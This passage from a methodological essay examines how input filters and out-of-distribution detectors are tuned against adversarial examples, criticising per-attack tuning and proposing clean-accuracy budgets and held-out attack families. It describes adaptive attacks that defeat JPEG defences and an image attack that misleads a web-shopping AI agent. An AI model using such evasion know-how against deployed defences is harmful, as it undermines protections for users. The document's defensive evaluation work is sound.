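The median dominates on the photographs for two reasons. First, colour photographs contain pixels of every brightness, so harsh rounding isn't usable. In an earlier version of the paper, 1-bit rounding cut a CIFAR-10 model's clean accuracy from 92.6% to 34.4%. Second, the L∞ attacks are much fainter than on the digits. None changed a pixel by more than about 0.016 on average, compared with 0.30 for FGSM and BIM on MNIST, and smoothing seems to undo much of a change that small. So the median is good at removing the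 L0 changes and at least as good as the alternatives at removing most of the others.

However, a small gap between the two rules does not show that a filter is robust. If the median filter is removed from the CIFAR-10 table, non-local means has the best score, or ties for it, against all eleven attacks, so per-attack tuning adds nothing to its average of 53.0%. Yet its accuracy is only 11% under the CW L0 attacks.

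The ImageNet results fall in between. Xu and colleagues had scores for nine attacks, because JSMA ran out of memory. Per-attack tuning averages 72.0%, and the best single setting, again the 2×2 median, averages 68.1%. The lowest score is 33% under both rules, but the single setting that achieves it is the 3×3 median. The 2×2 median drops to 22% under FGSM. A paper that reported "an average of 68.1% and a worst case of 33%" would therefore be combining results from two different filters. A developer who cares about the worst case should use the 3×3 median, which raises the lowest score by 11 points but lowers average robust accuracy by 0.9 points and clean accuracy by 3.3 points.

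### What a clean-accuracy budget would choose

A clean-accuracy budget takes account of the damage to clean images, which the previous rules leave out. The developer decides in advance how much clean accuracy the filter may lose, then takes the strongest filter within that limit. On CIFAR-10, a budget of 1 point allows only 5-bit rounding, which averages 20.5% over the eleven attacks. A budget of 2 points allows 4-bit rounding (44.8%), 4 points allows non-local means (53.0%), and 6 points allows the 2×2 median (77.3%).

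The last step, from non-local means to the median, raises average robust accuracy by 24.3 points and lowers clean accuracy by 1.9 points. Most of the gain comes from the four L0 attacks, which account for 235 of the 267 points added across all eleven attacks. A developer who expected only L2 attacks would gain less than 2 points of robust accuracy, about as much as the clean accuracy lost.

The budget should be fixed in advance because a small change in it can change the reported figure. A developer with a budget of 5 points would report 53.0%, and one with a budget of 6 points would report 77.3%. Either budget is defensible, so someone who has already seen the attack results could still tune on attacked data by choosing the budget that allows the best filter.

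The budget rule also needs a way to decide which filter is "strongest". A developer could choose the filter with the highest average robust accuracy, or the one that lowers clean accuracy most while staying within the budget. These two methods rank the filters in the same order on CIFAR-10, but not on MNIST. With a budget of half a percentage point on MNIST, the 3×3 median lowers clean accuracy most and averages 55.3% robust accuracy, while 1-bit rounding lowers it less and averages 62.7%. On ImageNet, the 2×2 median and non-local means have the same clean accuracy, 65.4%, but robust accuracies of 68.1% and 57.1%. A developer can use clean accuracy to judge how much filtering the model can tolerate, but it is a much weaker guide to which kind of filter to use.

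### The same filters as detectors

Xu and colleagues recommended the filters only as detectors, and here they were more careful about selection, at least in part.

For each dataset, they collected equal numbers of clean and attacked images and split them at random into two halves. They set the threshold using only the clean images in the first half, at a value that just under 5% of them exceeded, and measured performance on the second half. The detection rate is the share of successful attacks that the detector flags, so it leaves out attacked images that the model still classified correctly.

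Their results include a row with the best single filter for each attack, but they call that case "unrealistically optimistic" because the operator would have to know which attack is coming. The next table compares this row with the best fixed filter, using details from the workshop version of the paper, by Xu and colleagues. It also gives the equivalent figures for robust accuracy. All figures are simple averages over attacks, in percent, and the gaps are calculated from unrounded values.

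| Dataset | Robust accuracy, per-attack tuning | Robust accuracy, best single setting | Gap | Detection rate, per-attack tuning | Detection rate, best single setting | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 81.5 | 62.7 | 18.8 | 98.8 | 90.9 | 7.9 |
| ImageNet | 72.0 | 68.1 | 3.9 | 85.0 | 82.9 | 2.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 0.5 | 83.3 | 82.6 | 0.7 |

The datasets rank in the same order for detection, and for the same reason. On MNIST, a detector based on 1-bit rounding catches at least 98.9% of the examples from each L∞ and L2 attack but only 54% and 57% of those from the two CW L0 attacks.

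Instead of relying on a single filter, a detector can run several and flag an input if any of them changes the model's output too much. Combining 1-bit rounding with the 2×2 median raises the detection rates for the CW L0 attacks on MNIST to 93% and 92%, and the overall rate from 90.3% to 98.2%. Unlike the improvement from per-attack tuning, this one is real, because the operator can deploy both filters at once without knowing the attack. However, each extra filter is another source of false alarms, so the threshold has to go up.

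The choice of filters for these joint detectors is less convincing. Xu and colleagues tried several combinations on each dataset, kept the one with the best detection results across all the attacks, and then reported its results on those same attacks. They explain that an operator needs several filters to catch unknown attacks, but they didn't hold out any attack to stand in for an unknown one.

On MNIST the choice probably did little harm. The winning pair combines the best filter of each type and beats 1-bit rounding alone by more than 30 images. The margins are tiny on the colour datasets, where the joint detector beats the 2×2 median alone by 0.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.2 points on ImageNet, or about four and five attacked images. The combination chosen for ImageNet includes 5-bit rounding, which detects 59% of attacks by itself, although 3-bit rounding detects 76%. There may be a good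 reason for this, such as the milder filter raising fewer false alarms. But trying several combinations and keeping the best could easily produce a margin of five images, so these results are weak evidence that a joint detector is better than the median alone on photographs.

The threshold affects the headline detection rate far more than the choice of combination does. To compare their detectors with MagNet, a rival defence, Xu and colleagues adjusted the thresholds to match MagNet's false-positive rates. Lowering the false-positive rate from 3.98% to 0.40% on MNIST reduced the detection rate from 98.2% to 78.8%, and lowering it from 4.93% to 1.28% on CIFAR-10 reduced the detection rate from 84.5% to 61.9%. At these matched rates, MagNet detected more attacks than their detectors did on MNIST (95.6%) and fewer on CIFAR-10 (50.5%).

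In their earlier note, Xu and colleagues set no limit on false alarms. They picked the threshold that classified the most images correctly in a set that was half clean and half attacked. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught 95.3% of attacks but also flagged 20.3% of clean images. They blamed the model's poor clean accuracy, which was surely part of the cause. But their rule also gives false alarms and missed attacks equal weight, although clean inputs vastly outnumber attacked ones in most deployments. Some researchers still accept that many false alarms when they use the method as a baseline. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026), for example, runs the 2×2 median filter with a threshold set for a 20% false-positive rate on training data, so its detection rates for this filter aren't comparable with those at 5%.

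Setting the threshold on clean images alone doesn't guarantee the intended false-positive rate either. In the final version of the feature squeezing paper, the ImageNet detector flagged 8.33% of clean test images against a target of 5%. Xu and colleagues describe the rates on all three datasets as near 5%, but the ImageNet rate is well above that. In the workshop version, the same three filters had a slightly higher threshold, 1.248 instead of 1.213, and a false-positive rate of 4.70%. The detection rate barely differed, at 85.2% in the workshop version and 85.9% in the final one, so the main effect of missing the target was more false alarms.

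The likely cause is the small number of clean images. Each half of the ImageNet data contained about 450, so a rate of 5% is 22 or 23 images and a rate of 8.33% is 37 or 38. Choosing a threshold from 450 images gives the true false-positive rate a standard error of √(0.05 × 0.95/450), or 1.0 point. Measuring that rate on another 450 images has about the same standard error, and the two combine to about 1.5 points, so the result was 2.3 standard errors too high. An error that large is unlikely in any one result, but not extraordinary across three datasets and two versions of a paper. Clean images are easier to obtain than attacked ones, and newer work uses many more of them. *VoteAlign* (2026), which includes feature squeezing among its baselines, sets thresholds on 50,000 clean images and measures false alarms on another 100,000. With 50,000 images, the standard error from choosing the threshold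 falls to 0.1 points at a 5% target.

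## Choosing the setting on clean data

A developer can avoid fitting a filter to an attack by choosing the filter's setting before running any attack. The developer can pick the setting with the highest clean accuracy, or the strongest setting that keeps the loss of clean accuracy within a chosen limit. Another option is to tune on stand-ins for hostile inputs, which can be made from clean data by, for example, adding noise or leaving some classes out of training.

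### What speaks for each rule

Choosing the setting with the highest clean accuracy is standard practice in the rest of machine learning, and it does the least harm to ordinary users. But most filters have a parameter that controls their strength, and the weakest filter usually reduces clean accuracy the least. If "no filter" is a candidate, this rule will often select it.

The rule makes more sense for parameters that don't control strength. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applied it to diffusion purifiers, which add noise to an image and then remove it with an image-generating model. The output varies randomly between runs, so a vision-language model behind the purifier can process several purified copies and combine its answers. For each purifier, the paper kept the way of combining answers that had the highest clean accuracy. With one purifier,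 on questions about text in photographs, averaging over four copies lowered clean accuracy by 10.8 points, while a vote over 20 copies lowered it by 4.0. The vote takes more computing time, but there is no obvious reason to expect it to let more of an attack through.

A budget suits strength parameters better. If C₀ is the clean accuracy without a filter, C(s) the clean accuracy at setting s, and b the budget, the developer picks the strongest s for which

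C₀ − C(s) ≤ b.

The people who run the system can set b without knowing anything about attacks, since b is only how many extra mistakes they will accept on ordinary inputs. For a detector, the equivalent of b is the target false-positive rate, and developers can set thresholds for text detectors this way too. The rule requires settings that can be ordered by strength, as JPEG quality settings can.

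Some developers of other defences follow a similar rule. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) describes a method for removing backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker trained into a model. One parameter controls how much of the model's internal signal the method removes. The advice is to start at 10, lower the value if performance on clean data drops noticeably, and keep the largest value that does no harm, because a smaller one might leave part of the backdoor in place. This procedure amounts to a budget of about zero and needs no attacked data, but the default for a second parameter is based on an experiment that measured the attack's success at several values.

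Stand-ins for real attacks are most useful when a defence has several parameters and its settings can't be clearly ranked by strength. The developer can then choose the setting that scores best against the stand-ins, but it may work less well against real attacks.

### The JPEG sweep under a budget

Räber and colleagues tested eight JPEG qualities against four strengths of iterative FGSM, using two classifiers and the 3,925 validation images of Imagenette. The strengths are almost certainly L∞ distances of 2, 4, 8 and 12 of 255 brightness steps, although the table header labels them as L2. The scores at quality 25 match the paper's separate L∞ results at those strengths to within 0.6 points.

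The next table restates the sweep at 8/255 in the form needed to apply a budget. Without a filter, ResNet50 classifies 99.8% of the clean images correctly, and the vision transformer (ViT) classifies 99.9% correctly.

| JPEG quality | ResNet50, clean accuracy lost (points) | ResNet50, robust accuracy, static attack (%) | ViT, clean accuracy lost (points) | ViT, robust accuracy, static attack (%) |
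|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 0.0 | 15.3 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| 75 | 0.1 | 82.4 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 96.3 | 0.0 | 15.9 |
| 35 | 0.1 | 97.9 | 0.0 | 32.9 |
| 25 | 0.2 | 98.5 | 0.1 | 56.1 |
| 15 | 0.7 | 98.4 | 0.3 | 84.5 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 97.9 | 0.7 | 92.5 |
| 5 | 6.7 | 92.7 | 5.9 | 91.1 |

Choosing the setting with the highest clean accuracy works badly here. For ResNet50, this selects quality 95, which has a robust accuracy of 15.3%. Quality 35 has a robust accuracy of 97.9%, and its clean accuracy is 0.1 points lower, a difference of about four images. For the ViT, four quality settings tie for the highest clean accuracy at 99.9%, but their robust accuracies range from 1.2% to 32.9%.

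With the ViT, a budget of 0.1 points selects quality 25, which gives a robust accuracy of 56.1%. A budget of 0.5 points gives 84.5%, and a budget of 1 point gives 92.5%, the highest score in the column. With ResNet50, the same three budgets give 97.9%, 98.5% and 98.4%, so the choice of budget hardly matters.

Robust accuracy is roughly clean accuracy multiplied by the share of correctly classified images that stay correct under attack. On the ViT, lowering quality from 15 to 10 raises that share from 84.8% to 93.2% and barely changes clean accuracy. Lowering it from 10 to 5 raises the share only to 96.9%, while clean accuracy falls from 99.2% to 94.0%. The best setting is therefore quality 10, the last one before clean accuracy drops sharply, and any budget from 0.7 to just under 5.9 points finds it, as a search on attacked data would. A budget works well when a filter defeats most of the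 attack with little loss of clean accuracy, and clean accuracy then falls quickly at stronger settings.

Räber and colleagues ran the same sweep on HiFiC and ELIC, two neural networks trained to compress images. HiFiC has three settings and ELIC has six. The table below shows all three filters under five budgets, again at 8/255 and against the static attack. "Strongest" means the setting that keeps the least data.

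| Filter and classifier | Best score in the sweep (%) | Budget 0.1 | Budget 0.5 | Budget 1 | Budget 2 | Budget 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, ResNet50 | 98.5 | 97.9 | 98.5 | 98.4 | 97.9 | 97.9 |
| JPEG, ViT | 92.5 | 56.1 | 84.5 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 92.5 |
| HiFiC, ResNet50 | 98.3 | none fits | 98.3 | 98.3 | 98.3 | 96.5 |
| HiFiC, ViT | 98.3 | 92.1 | 98.3 | 98.3 | 98.3 | 98.3 |
| ELIC, ResNet50 | 98.9 | 98.4 | 98.4 | 98.9 | 97.9 | 95.3 |
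| ELIC, ViT | 96.8 | 67.5 | 95.5 | 96.8 | 96.8 | 95.5 |

A budget of 1 point gives the best setting in five of the six rows and falls 0.1 points short of it in the other. Setting the budget too high loses little robustness, at most 3.6 points with a budget of 5, whereas a budget of 0.1 loses up to 36.4 points.

The budget has to be set for the task at hand, and it does not follow from these results that 1 point is right in general. That figure looks good only because the attack scores are already known, and Imagenette is an unusually easy task. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same group, measured ResNet50 on the full ImageNet task, where one round of JPEG lowered its clean accuracy from 80.6% to 71.5%. A developer with a 1-point budget would have had to reject that setting.

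### Fixing the budget before the attack

As with the CIFAR-10 filters, a developer who has already seen the ViT's scores could pick the budget with the best score. Budgets of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 point all seem strict, and a reader who sees only the final choice can't tell that the developer made it after seeing the scores.

The best budget also depends on how strong the attack is. The next table gives the ViT's robust accuracy with JPEG at each strength in the sweep.

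| Rule | Quality chosen | 2/255 (%) | 4/255 (%) | 8/255 (%) | 12/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest clean accuracy (strongest of the tied settings) | 35 | 95.5 | 78.6 | 32.9 | 11.0 |
| Budget of 0.1 points | 25 | 97.4 | 89.8 | 56.1 | 26.4 |
| Budget of 0.5 points | 15 | 98.5 | 95.8 | 84.5 | 63.6 |
| Budget of 1 point | 10 | 98.3 | 96.8 | 92.5 | 85.4 |
| Budget of 6 points | 5 | 93.2 | 92.5 | 91.1 | 89.6 |
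| Tuned on each strength | 15, 10, 10, 5 | 98.5 | 96.8 | 92.5 | 89.6 |

The best quality is 15 against the weakest attack and 5 against the strongest. The bottom row is therefore also tuned per attack, and no single quality achieves all four of its scores. A developer who tuned at 2/255 alone would pick quality 15 and get 63.6% at 12/255. The setting chosen under the 1-point budget scores at most 4.2 points below the bottom row, but a developer would have to run the attacks to know that.

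A developer may also be unable to measure a very small budget. On 3,925 images, 0.1 points is about four images. If compression turns four right answers wrong and corrects none, the standard error of the loss is about √4/3,925, or 0.05 points, so quality 25 could easily fall on the other side of the limit in a new sample. The loss at quality 10 is about 27 images, with a standard error of 0.13 points, so it is a little over two standard errors inside a 1-point limit.

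Lin and colleagues compared filters on a harder problem, with a limit on how much clean accuracy each could lose. An AI agent looked at a web-shop page and had to pick the right product out of five, while an attacker altered the photo of one wrong product by up to 64 of 255 steps. Their diffusion purifier lowered clean accuracy by 3.0 points and kept 85.0% robust accuracy. For JPEG, rounding and added noise, they chose the setting that lowered clean accuracy the most while staying within the same limit. The best of these kept 40.0% robust accuracy. JPEG at quality 10 kept 68.3%, but it exceeded the limit by lowering clean accuracy 7.5 points.

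In this experiment, the filter setting chosen within the limit on clean-page loss does much worse against the attack than the setting tuned on attacked data. This is probably in part because the attacker had optimised some of the changes to survive JPEG compression, rescaling, noise and blur, so JPEG has to do visible damage before it removes much of the attack. The limit also affects how large the purifier's advantage looks, which is 45.0 points over filters with the same clean-page loss and 16.7 points over the best JPEG setting with no limit on that loss. Both comparisons are legitimate, though the first is fairer to users of the clean system. Since the limit was set by the purifier's own loss on clean pages, nobody could adjust it to improve the result. However, it was not very precise, because with 200 clean pages the 95% interval for the 3.0-point loss ran from −0.3 to 6.5. On a separate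 set of pages, the purifier lost only 1.0 point.

Räber and colleagues chose JPEG quality 25 partly because it had been used in earlier work by Shin and Song, who showed in 2017 that attackers could get through JPEG. They also wanted results that were comparable across compression methods, so for ELIC they preferred a setting that kept about as much data as their chosen HiFiC setting. Reasons like these leave a developer less freedom to chase a high score. But "does not degrade the baseline accuracy" isn't a rule that someone else could apply. Quality 25 lowers the ViT's accuracy by 0.1 points and quality 10 lowers it by 0.7, and the paper gives no limit that would allow one and rule out the other.

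### The same settings under an adaptive attack

Räber and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack at every quality. At 8/255, ResNet50's robust accuracy under this attack was 9.4% at quality 95 and peaked at only 21.8%, at quality 15. The ViT's accuracy peaked at 4.8%, at quality 10. A 1-point budget selects these same qualities for the two classifiers, so in this sweep it also finds the best setting against the adaptive attack.

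This changes whether stronger compression is worth its cost. On the ViT, going from quality 25 to quality 10 costs 0.6 points on clean images. Against the static attack it gains 36.4 points. If a share a of all inputs is attacked, the change pays off when

36.4a > 0.6(1 − a),

which is true once 1.6% of inputs are attacked. Against the adaptive attack the gain is only 1.1 points, and the same calculation requires 35% of inputs to be attacked. A developer who justifies a generous budget with static scores may be giving up clean accuracy for very little.

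The number of times a filter compresses the image is also a setting, and choosing it on clean data leads here to misleadingly high robust accuracy. With ResNet50 and JPEG at quality 25, Räber and colleagues computed the attack through every round of compression. Robust accuracy at 8/255 was 21.1% with one round, 92.7% with five and 99.0% with fifty. Clean accuracy fell only from 99.6% to 99.4%, so a rule that allows it to drop by half a point would permit all fifty rounds. Nothing about this choice looks suspicious, and the attack takes the filter into account.

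The follow-up paper traced most of that gain to gradient masking, in which a defence makes the attacker's gradient useless without making the model much harder to fool. On ImageNet, Räber and colleagues attacked a filter with fifty rounds of JPEG but computed the gradient through fewer of them:

| Rounds in the attacker's gradient | Robust accuracy with fifty rounds of JPEG (%) |
|---|---|
| 50 | 67.9 |
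| 10 | 58.8 |
| 5 | 43.6 |
| 1 | 7.1 |

The filtered model scored 69.9% without an attack. With a single round of JPEG, it scored 5.5% when attacked directly, so the other forty-nine rounds added almost nothing.

Even one round of JPEG looked more robust than it was. They tried several adaptive attacks on it at 8/255 and reported the most damaging one for each classifier. On ResNet50, the direct gradient left 5.2% robust accuracy, but training a second network to imitate JPEG and using its gradient left 0.24%. On the ViT, the most damaging attack ran JPEG normally but ignored it when computing the gradient, which left 0.04%. When robust accuracy is that low, it makes no practical difference which JPEG quality a developer chooses or how they choose it.

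### Stand-ins for unknown inputs

Most of the evidence on stand-ins comes from out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, where a detector flags inputs unlike the model's training data, such as a photo of a house number given to a model trained on animals and vehicles. These inputs aren't attacks, but the tuning problem is similar because the developer can't know in advance which inputs the detector will face.

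ODIN, an early out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, makes a small change to each image before scoring it. Its developers searched for the best size of that change separately for each OOD test dataset, which is similar to tuning a defence separately for each attack. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) instead used a single value for all datasets, chosen from six candidates using only clean validation images.

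Other papers made artificial OOD data. *Can multi-label classification networks know what they don't know?* (2021) tuned two detectors on random noise, on averages of two ordinary images, and on ordinary images cut into 16 patches and shuffled. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using an Ensemble of Self Supervised Leave-out Classifiers* (2018) trained several classifiers, each with a different group of classes left out to serve as OOD data. It still used a few real OOD images to choose which version of each classifier to keep.

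FGSM images can also stand in for OOD images during tuning. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) compares this with tuning on real OOD images. The detector was set to accept 95% of ordinary images, and the paper reports the share of OOD images it caught for 18 combinations of classifier, training data and OOD data. In 12 of the 18, tuning on FGSM images lowered the detection rate by less than two percentage points or raised it slightly. In five, the rate fell by between 20 and 50 points. A developer could not have told from the clean data which result to expect. The largest drop, from 91.9% to 41.9%, was for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, and tested on pictures of house numbers. In that case, ODIN tuned on FGSM images caught only 12.2%, less than the 20.3% caught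 using the classifier's own confidence.

Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, found that real OOD data are not a safe choice either, because the ranking of detectors changed with the dataset they used for tuning. Their alternative relies entirely on left-out classes:

1. Pick M classes at random from the training data and set them aside.
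2. Train a new copy of the classifier on the remaining classes. To this copy, the M classes are unfamiliar.
3. Repeat with other random choices to get N classifiers, each with its own left-out classes.
4. For each classifier, draw S tuning sets, each with equal numbers of familiar and left-out images.
5. Search for the detector parameters φ with the best average score over all N × S sets.
6. Do this for several values of M, score each winner on freshly drawn tuning sets, and keep the best.
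7. Use the resulting parameters with the original classifier, which has seen every class.

The score is the AUROC, the probability that the detector finds a random OOD image more suspicious than a random ordinary one. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect detector gets 100%. Step 5 therefore maximises

A(φ, M) = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/S) Σⱼ AUROC(φ; classifier i, tuning set j).

Averaging over many classifiers keeps the parameters from depending on one lucky choice of classes, but this step needs the most computation. On CIFAR-10, Mondal and colleagues tried five values of M with ten random choices each, and so trained 50 classifiers.

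They compared this method with tuning on pure noise images and on FGSM images, and used the same procedure to choose each method's parameters, such as the noise level. The table below averages their published AUROC scores over 27 combinations of classifier and OOD test set.

| Detector | Parameters to tune | Noise images (%) | FGSM images (%) | Left-out classes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 1 | 84.1 | 84.5 | 85.2 |
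| ASH | 1 | 82.6 | 83.8 | 83.4 |
| KNN | 1 | 81.2 | 83.3 | 83.3 |
| VRA | 3 | 78.0 | 83.9 | 85.1 |
| PLF | 7 | 79.7 | 82.1 | 84.9 |

Left-out classes help most with the two detectors that have several parameters, where they beat noise by 5 to 7 points and FGSM by 1 to 3. For detectors with one parameter, the choice between FGSM and left-out classes matters little. One would expect this from overfitting, since a detector with seven parameters has more ways to adapt to the quirks of noise.

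Mondal and colleagues emphasise counts of wins, which are less informative. Using left-out classes gives the best result on all six CIFAR-10 test sets with KNN, but by less than 0.1 points on each. The text also says the method has the best PLF score on all five test sets for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, but the table shows this on only three.

The method does fairly well against tuning on real OOD images, with averages ranging from 2.7 points better to 3.4 points worse. On the two ImageNet benchmarks, tuning on left-out classes does better in eight of ten comparisons when the OOD images resemble the training data, mostly by small margins. Tuning on real OOD data does better in all ten comparisons where the OOD images look very different. Left-out classes come from the same collection as the training data, so they are probably better suited to tuning for OOD images that resemble it. The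 comparison on very different images is also somewhat unfair, because the real tuning images came from the same source as one of the test sets.

These results give the developer of a filter against attacks only indirect evidence. FGSM images can stand in for unfamiliar photographs, but using them to tune a defence against attacks means tuning on attacked data. A filter that transforms the image, such as JPEG, can't be tuned on left-out classes, because the classifier has no right answer for the filter to restore. Noisy copies of clean images have right answers, but random noise isn't aimed at the model's weaknesses, so the setting that removes it best may do little against an attack. For a filter with one strength parameter, a budget is simpler and requires no assumption about what an attack looks like.

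## Tuning on some attacks and testing on others

A developer can set a filter's strength by limiting the loss of clean accuracy, but clean accuracy is a weak guide to which kind of filter will remove an attack. A developer who has to choose between rounding and smoothing, or set several parameters at once, will usually want to use attacked data. This is reasonable as long as they keep some attacks out of tuning and use those only for testing.

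### The protocol

Before running any attack, the developer writes down the candidate settings and the rule for choosing among them, including how to break ties. The developer then splits the images between tuning and testing, so that luck with particular images doesn't carry over into the test. After that, the developer groups the attacks into families and starts tuning.

```
S = candidate settings; rule = selection rule     (both fixed in advance)
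split the images into TUNE and TEST
group the attacks into families F1, ..., Fm

for each family Fk:
    s[k] = rule(S, all attacks outside Fk, images in TUNE)
    for each attack a in Fk:
        r[a] = robust accuracy of s[k] under a, on images in TEST

report every s[k] and every r[a], and mark the lowest r[a]
deploy rule(S, all attacks, images in TUNE)
```

Each pass through the outer loop is a fold. A suitable rule might be to consider only settings that lower clean accuracy by at most 2 points, and choose the one whose lowest attack-family score is highest. The rule should use scores for families rather than single attacks, because a plain average over attacks would give five versions of PGD five times the weight of an attack with only one version.

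The developer looks at the test scores only once. A developer who sees a poor score on one fold, adds a new setting and runs the loop again is then tuning on the test images and the held-out attacks.

The rule may pick different settings in different folds, so the fold scores estimate how well a setting chosen by the rule does against a family that had no influence on the choice. The last line of the pseudocode then applies the rule to all the families, which leaves no attack to test the deployed setting on. The same is true of cross-validation in ordinary machine learning. A developer who needs a score for the deployed setting should keep one more family out of the whole procedure and test the setting on it at the end.

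Rotation takes little extra computation, because every fold uses the same table of scores on the tuning images. With 8 settings and 6 attacks, filling that table takes 48 runs if each attack is recomputed against each setting. Testing adds only 6 runs, because each attack belongs to one family and is run only against the setting chosen in the fold that holds out that family.

The lowest score tends to understate robustness slightly, for the same reason that the top score of a sweep tends to overstate it. This is the safer direction for an error. If four attacks all had a true robust accuracy of 60%, and the developer tested each on 1,000 images with independent errors, the lowest of the four scores would average 1.6 points below 60% (1.03 × √(0.6 × 0.4/1,000)).

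### Which attacks count as different

Iterative FGSM and PGD take up two rows in a results table, but a developer who tunes on one and tests on the other has held out almost nothing. Both attacks repeat the same step,

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓℓ(xₜ, y))),

where α is the step size and "clip" keeps the result within ε of the original image. Only the starting point differs, so they tend to produce the same kind of faint, widespread change, and a filter setting that removes one will usually remove the other. Running PGD with a new random seed changes even less.

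Standard collections of attacks contain near-duplicates too. *Does simple trump complex?* (Brooks, Davel and Mouton, 2025) describes AutoAttack, the usual benchmark for robust classifiers, as four attacks: two improved versions of PGD; FAB, which looks for the nearest point on the boundary between classes; and Square, which tries random square-shaped changes and needs only the model's outputs. A developer who tunes on two of these, chosen at random, and tests on the other two has a two-in-three chance of tuning on one version of PGD and testing on the other. The two versions belong in one family. FAB probably belongs with DeepFool, because both repeatedly approximate the boundary as flat.

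For a filter, the kind of change an attack makes to an image matters more than how the attack finds that change. On the handwritten digits that Xu and colleagues used, the three filters ranked in the same order against FGSM and iterative FGSM, and in the reverse order against the L0 attacks. The L0 version of CW therefore belongs in the same group as JSMA, even though most of its method is the same as the L2 version's.

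Attacks should also be split by strength, because the defence's best setting can change with attack strength, as the best JPEG quality did in the sweep by Räber and colleagues. It is sensible to keep the strongest version of each attack for the test. Holding out a whole attack family means holding it out at every strength.

For transfer attacks, which an attacker computes on one model and uses on another, the developer should also tune and test on images from different source models. Otherwise the setting may be fitted to peculiarities of the models that produced the tuning images.

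### Detectors tuned on the wrong inputs

The best evidence on how much this kind of split matters comes from out-of-distribution detection. In *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019) criticised the usual design, which draws the outliers for tuning and testing from the same dataset. They instead used one dataset of ordinary images, a second of outliers for tuning, and a third of outliers for testing. They rotated through seven image collections and two kinds of random noise, which gave 308 usable triplets, and compared the results with those from 46 pairs under the usual design.

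One detector was a neural network trained to separate the ordinary images from the tuning outliers. It was almost perfect on new images from the same two datasets. On outliers from a third dataset, its average accuracy was 68%, where guessing gives 50%. In general, detectors with more freedom to fit the tuning outliers lost the most accuracy. ODIN did best on larger, more varied images, but its average accuracy was still below 80%.

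The true drop may be larger than these averages suggest. Three of the seven collections consist of small greyscale images of digits, letters and clothing, and a detector tuned on digits and tested on letters is still working with similar images.

Choosing from a short list of filters gives only limited protection against overfitting to the tuning attacks, even though a filter with a single quality setting has much less freedom than a neural network. On the handwritten digits, tuning on L∞ attacks with only three filters to choose from selected one that failed on every image under the CW L0 attacks.

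*Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity* (Techapanurak, Suganuma and Okatani, 2019) applied the three-dataset test to the detector that Lee and colleagues had introduced a year earlier. This detector uses the Mahalanobis distance to measure how far an image lies from each training class inside the network. The table shows how well it recognised pictures of house numbers as unfamiliar, first with its parameters tuned on house numbers and then with them tuned on other datasets. The last column gives the scores of a baseline that uses the classifier's own confidence and has nothing to tune. Scores are AUROC, for which guessing gives 50%.

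| Classifier and training data | Tuned on house numbers (%) | Tuned on other datasets, average (%) | Standard deviation (points) | Untuned baseline (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 98.9 | 82.9 | 27.9 | 90.3 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 96.5 | 68.9 | 29.7 | 77.4 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 99.3 | 98.6 | 0.8 | 94.4 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 98.0 | 86.7 | 16.7 | 79.8 |

(The paper labels the rows of the three-dataset results as tuning sets. But the baseline figures, which involve no tuning, match those for the same datasets as test sets, so the table above reads them that way.)

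With the right tuning data, the Mahalanobis detector beats the baseline in every row, but with other tuning data its average falls below the baseline for both DenseNets. Even more worryingly, some choices of tuning data must have produced a detector that did worse than guessing. The standard deviation in the first row is 27.9 points, and it could have been at most about √((100 − 82.9) × (82.9 − 50)), or 23.7 points, if every run had scored between 50% and 100%.

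One experiment isn't enough, because a developer who tested only the Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 (third row) would have concluded that the tuning data hardly matter.

No tuning set was best for every test set, either. For a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, tuning on handwritten digits or letters gave the best detection of clothing images, while tuning on photographs or random noise gave the best detection of shrunken ImageNet photographs. Mondal and colleagues found that newer detectors are also sensitive to the choice of tuning set, which can change their ranking.

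Techapanurak and colleagues avoid the problem by using a detector that has no parameters to tune. It scored 96.9% to 99.5% in the four cases above, but its change to the classifier lowered clean accuracy by 0.2 to 2.5 points.

### Settings that help against one attack and hurt against another

Outliers don't adapt to a model's weaknesses, so these results apply only loosely to attacks. Zimmer and Karame provide more direct evidence from experiments with a transfer attack and a query attack, which tests altered images on the model itself. They varied four training parameters one at a time: the learning rate; weight decay, which pulls the model's weights towards zero; batch size, the number of images per training step; and momentum, which pushes each step in the direction of the last.

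The effects were largest when several models classified images together. In the next table, three models, each trained on a different third of the CIFAR-10 training data, classify an image by averaging their outputs. Each row changes one parameter from its default.

| Change | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy, transfer attack (%) | Robust accuracy, query attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate, 0.1 to 0.001 | 92 → 83 | 7 → 66 | 48 → 32 |
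| Weight decay, 0.0005 to 0.000001 | 92 → 82 | 6 → 64 | 46 → 35 |
| Batch size, 128 to 2,048 | 92 → 79 | 5 → 66 | 48 → 34 |
| Momentum, 0.9 to 0.8 | 92 → 91 | 7 → 24 | 45 → 44 |

Each of the first three changes raises robustness to the transfer attack by about 60 points, but lowers robustness to the query attack by 11 to 16 points and clean accuracy by 9 to 13 points. Lowering momentum helps less but barely reduces query robustness or clean accuracy. According to the paper's summary, tuning the learning rate improves robustness by "up to 64%" against transfer attacks and "up to 28%" against query attacks. These figures match the percentage-point gains for this same group of three models, from 2% to 66% and from 20% to 48%, but no single learning rate achieves both gains.

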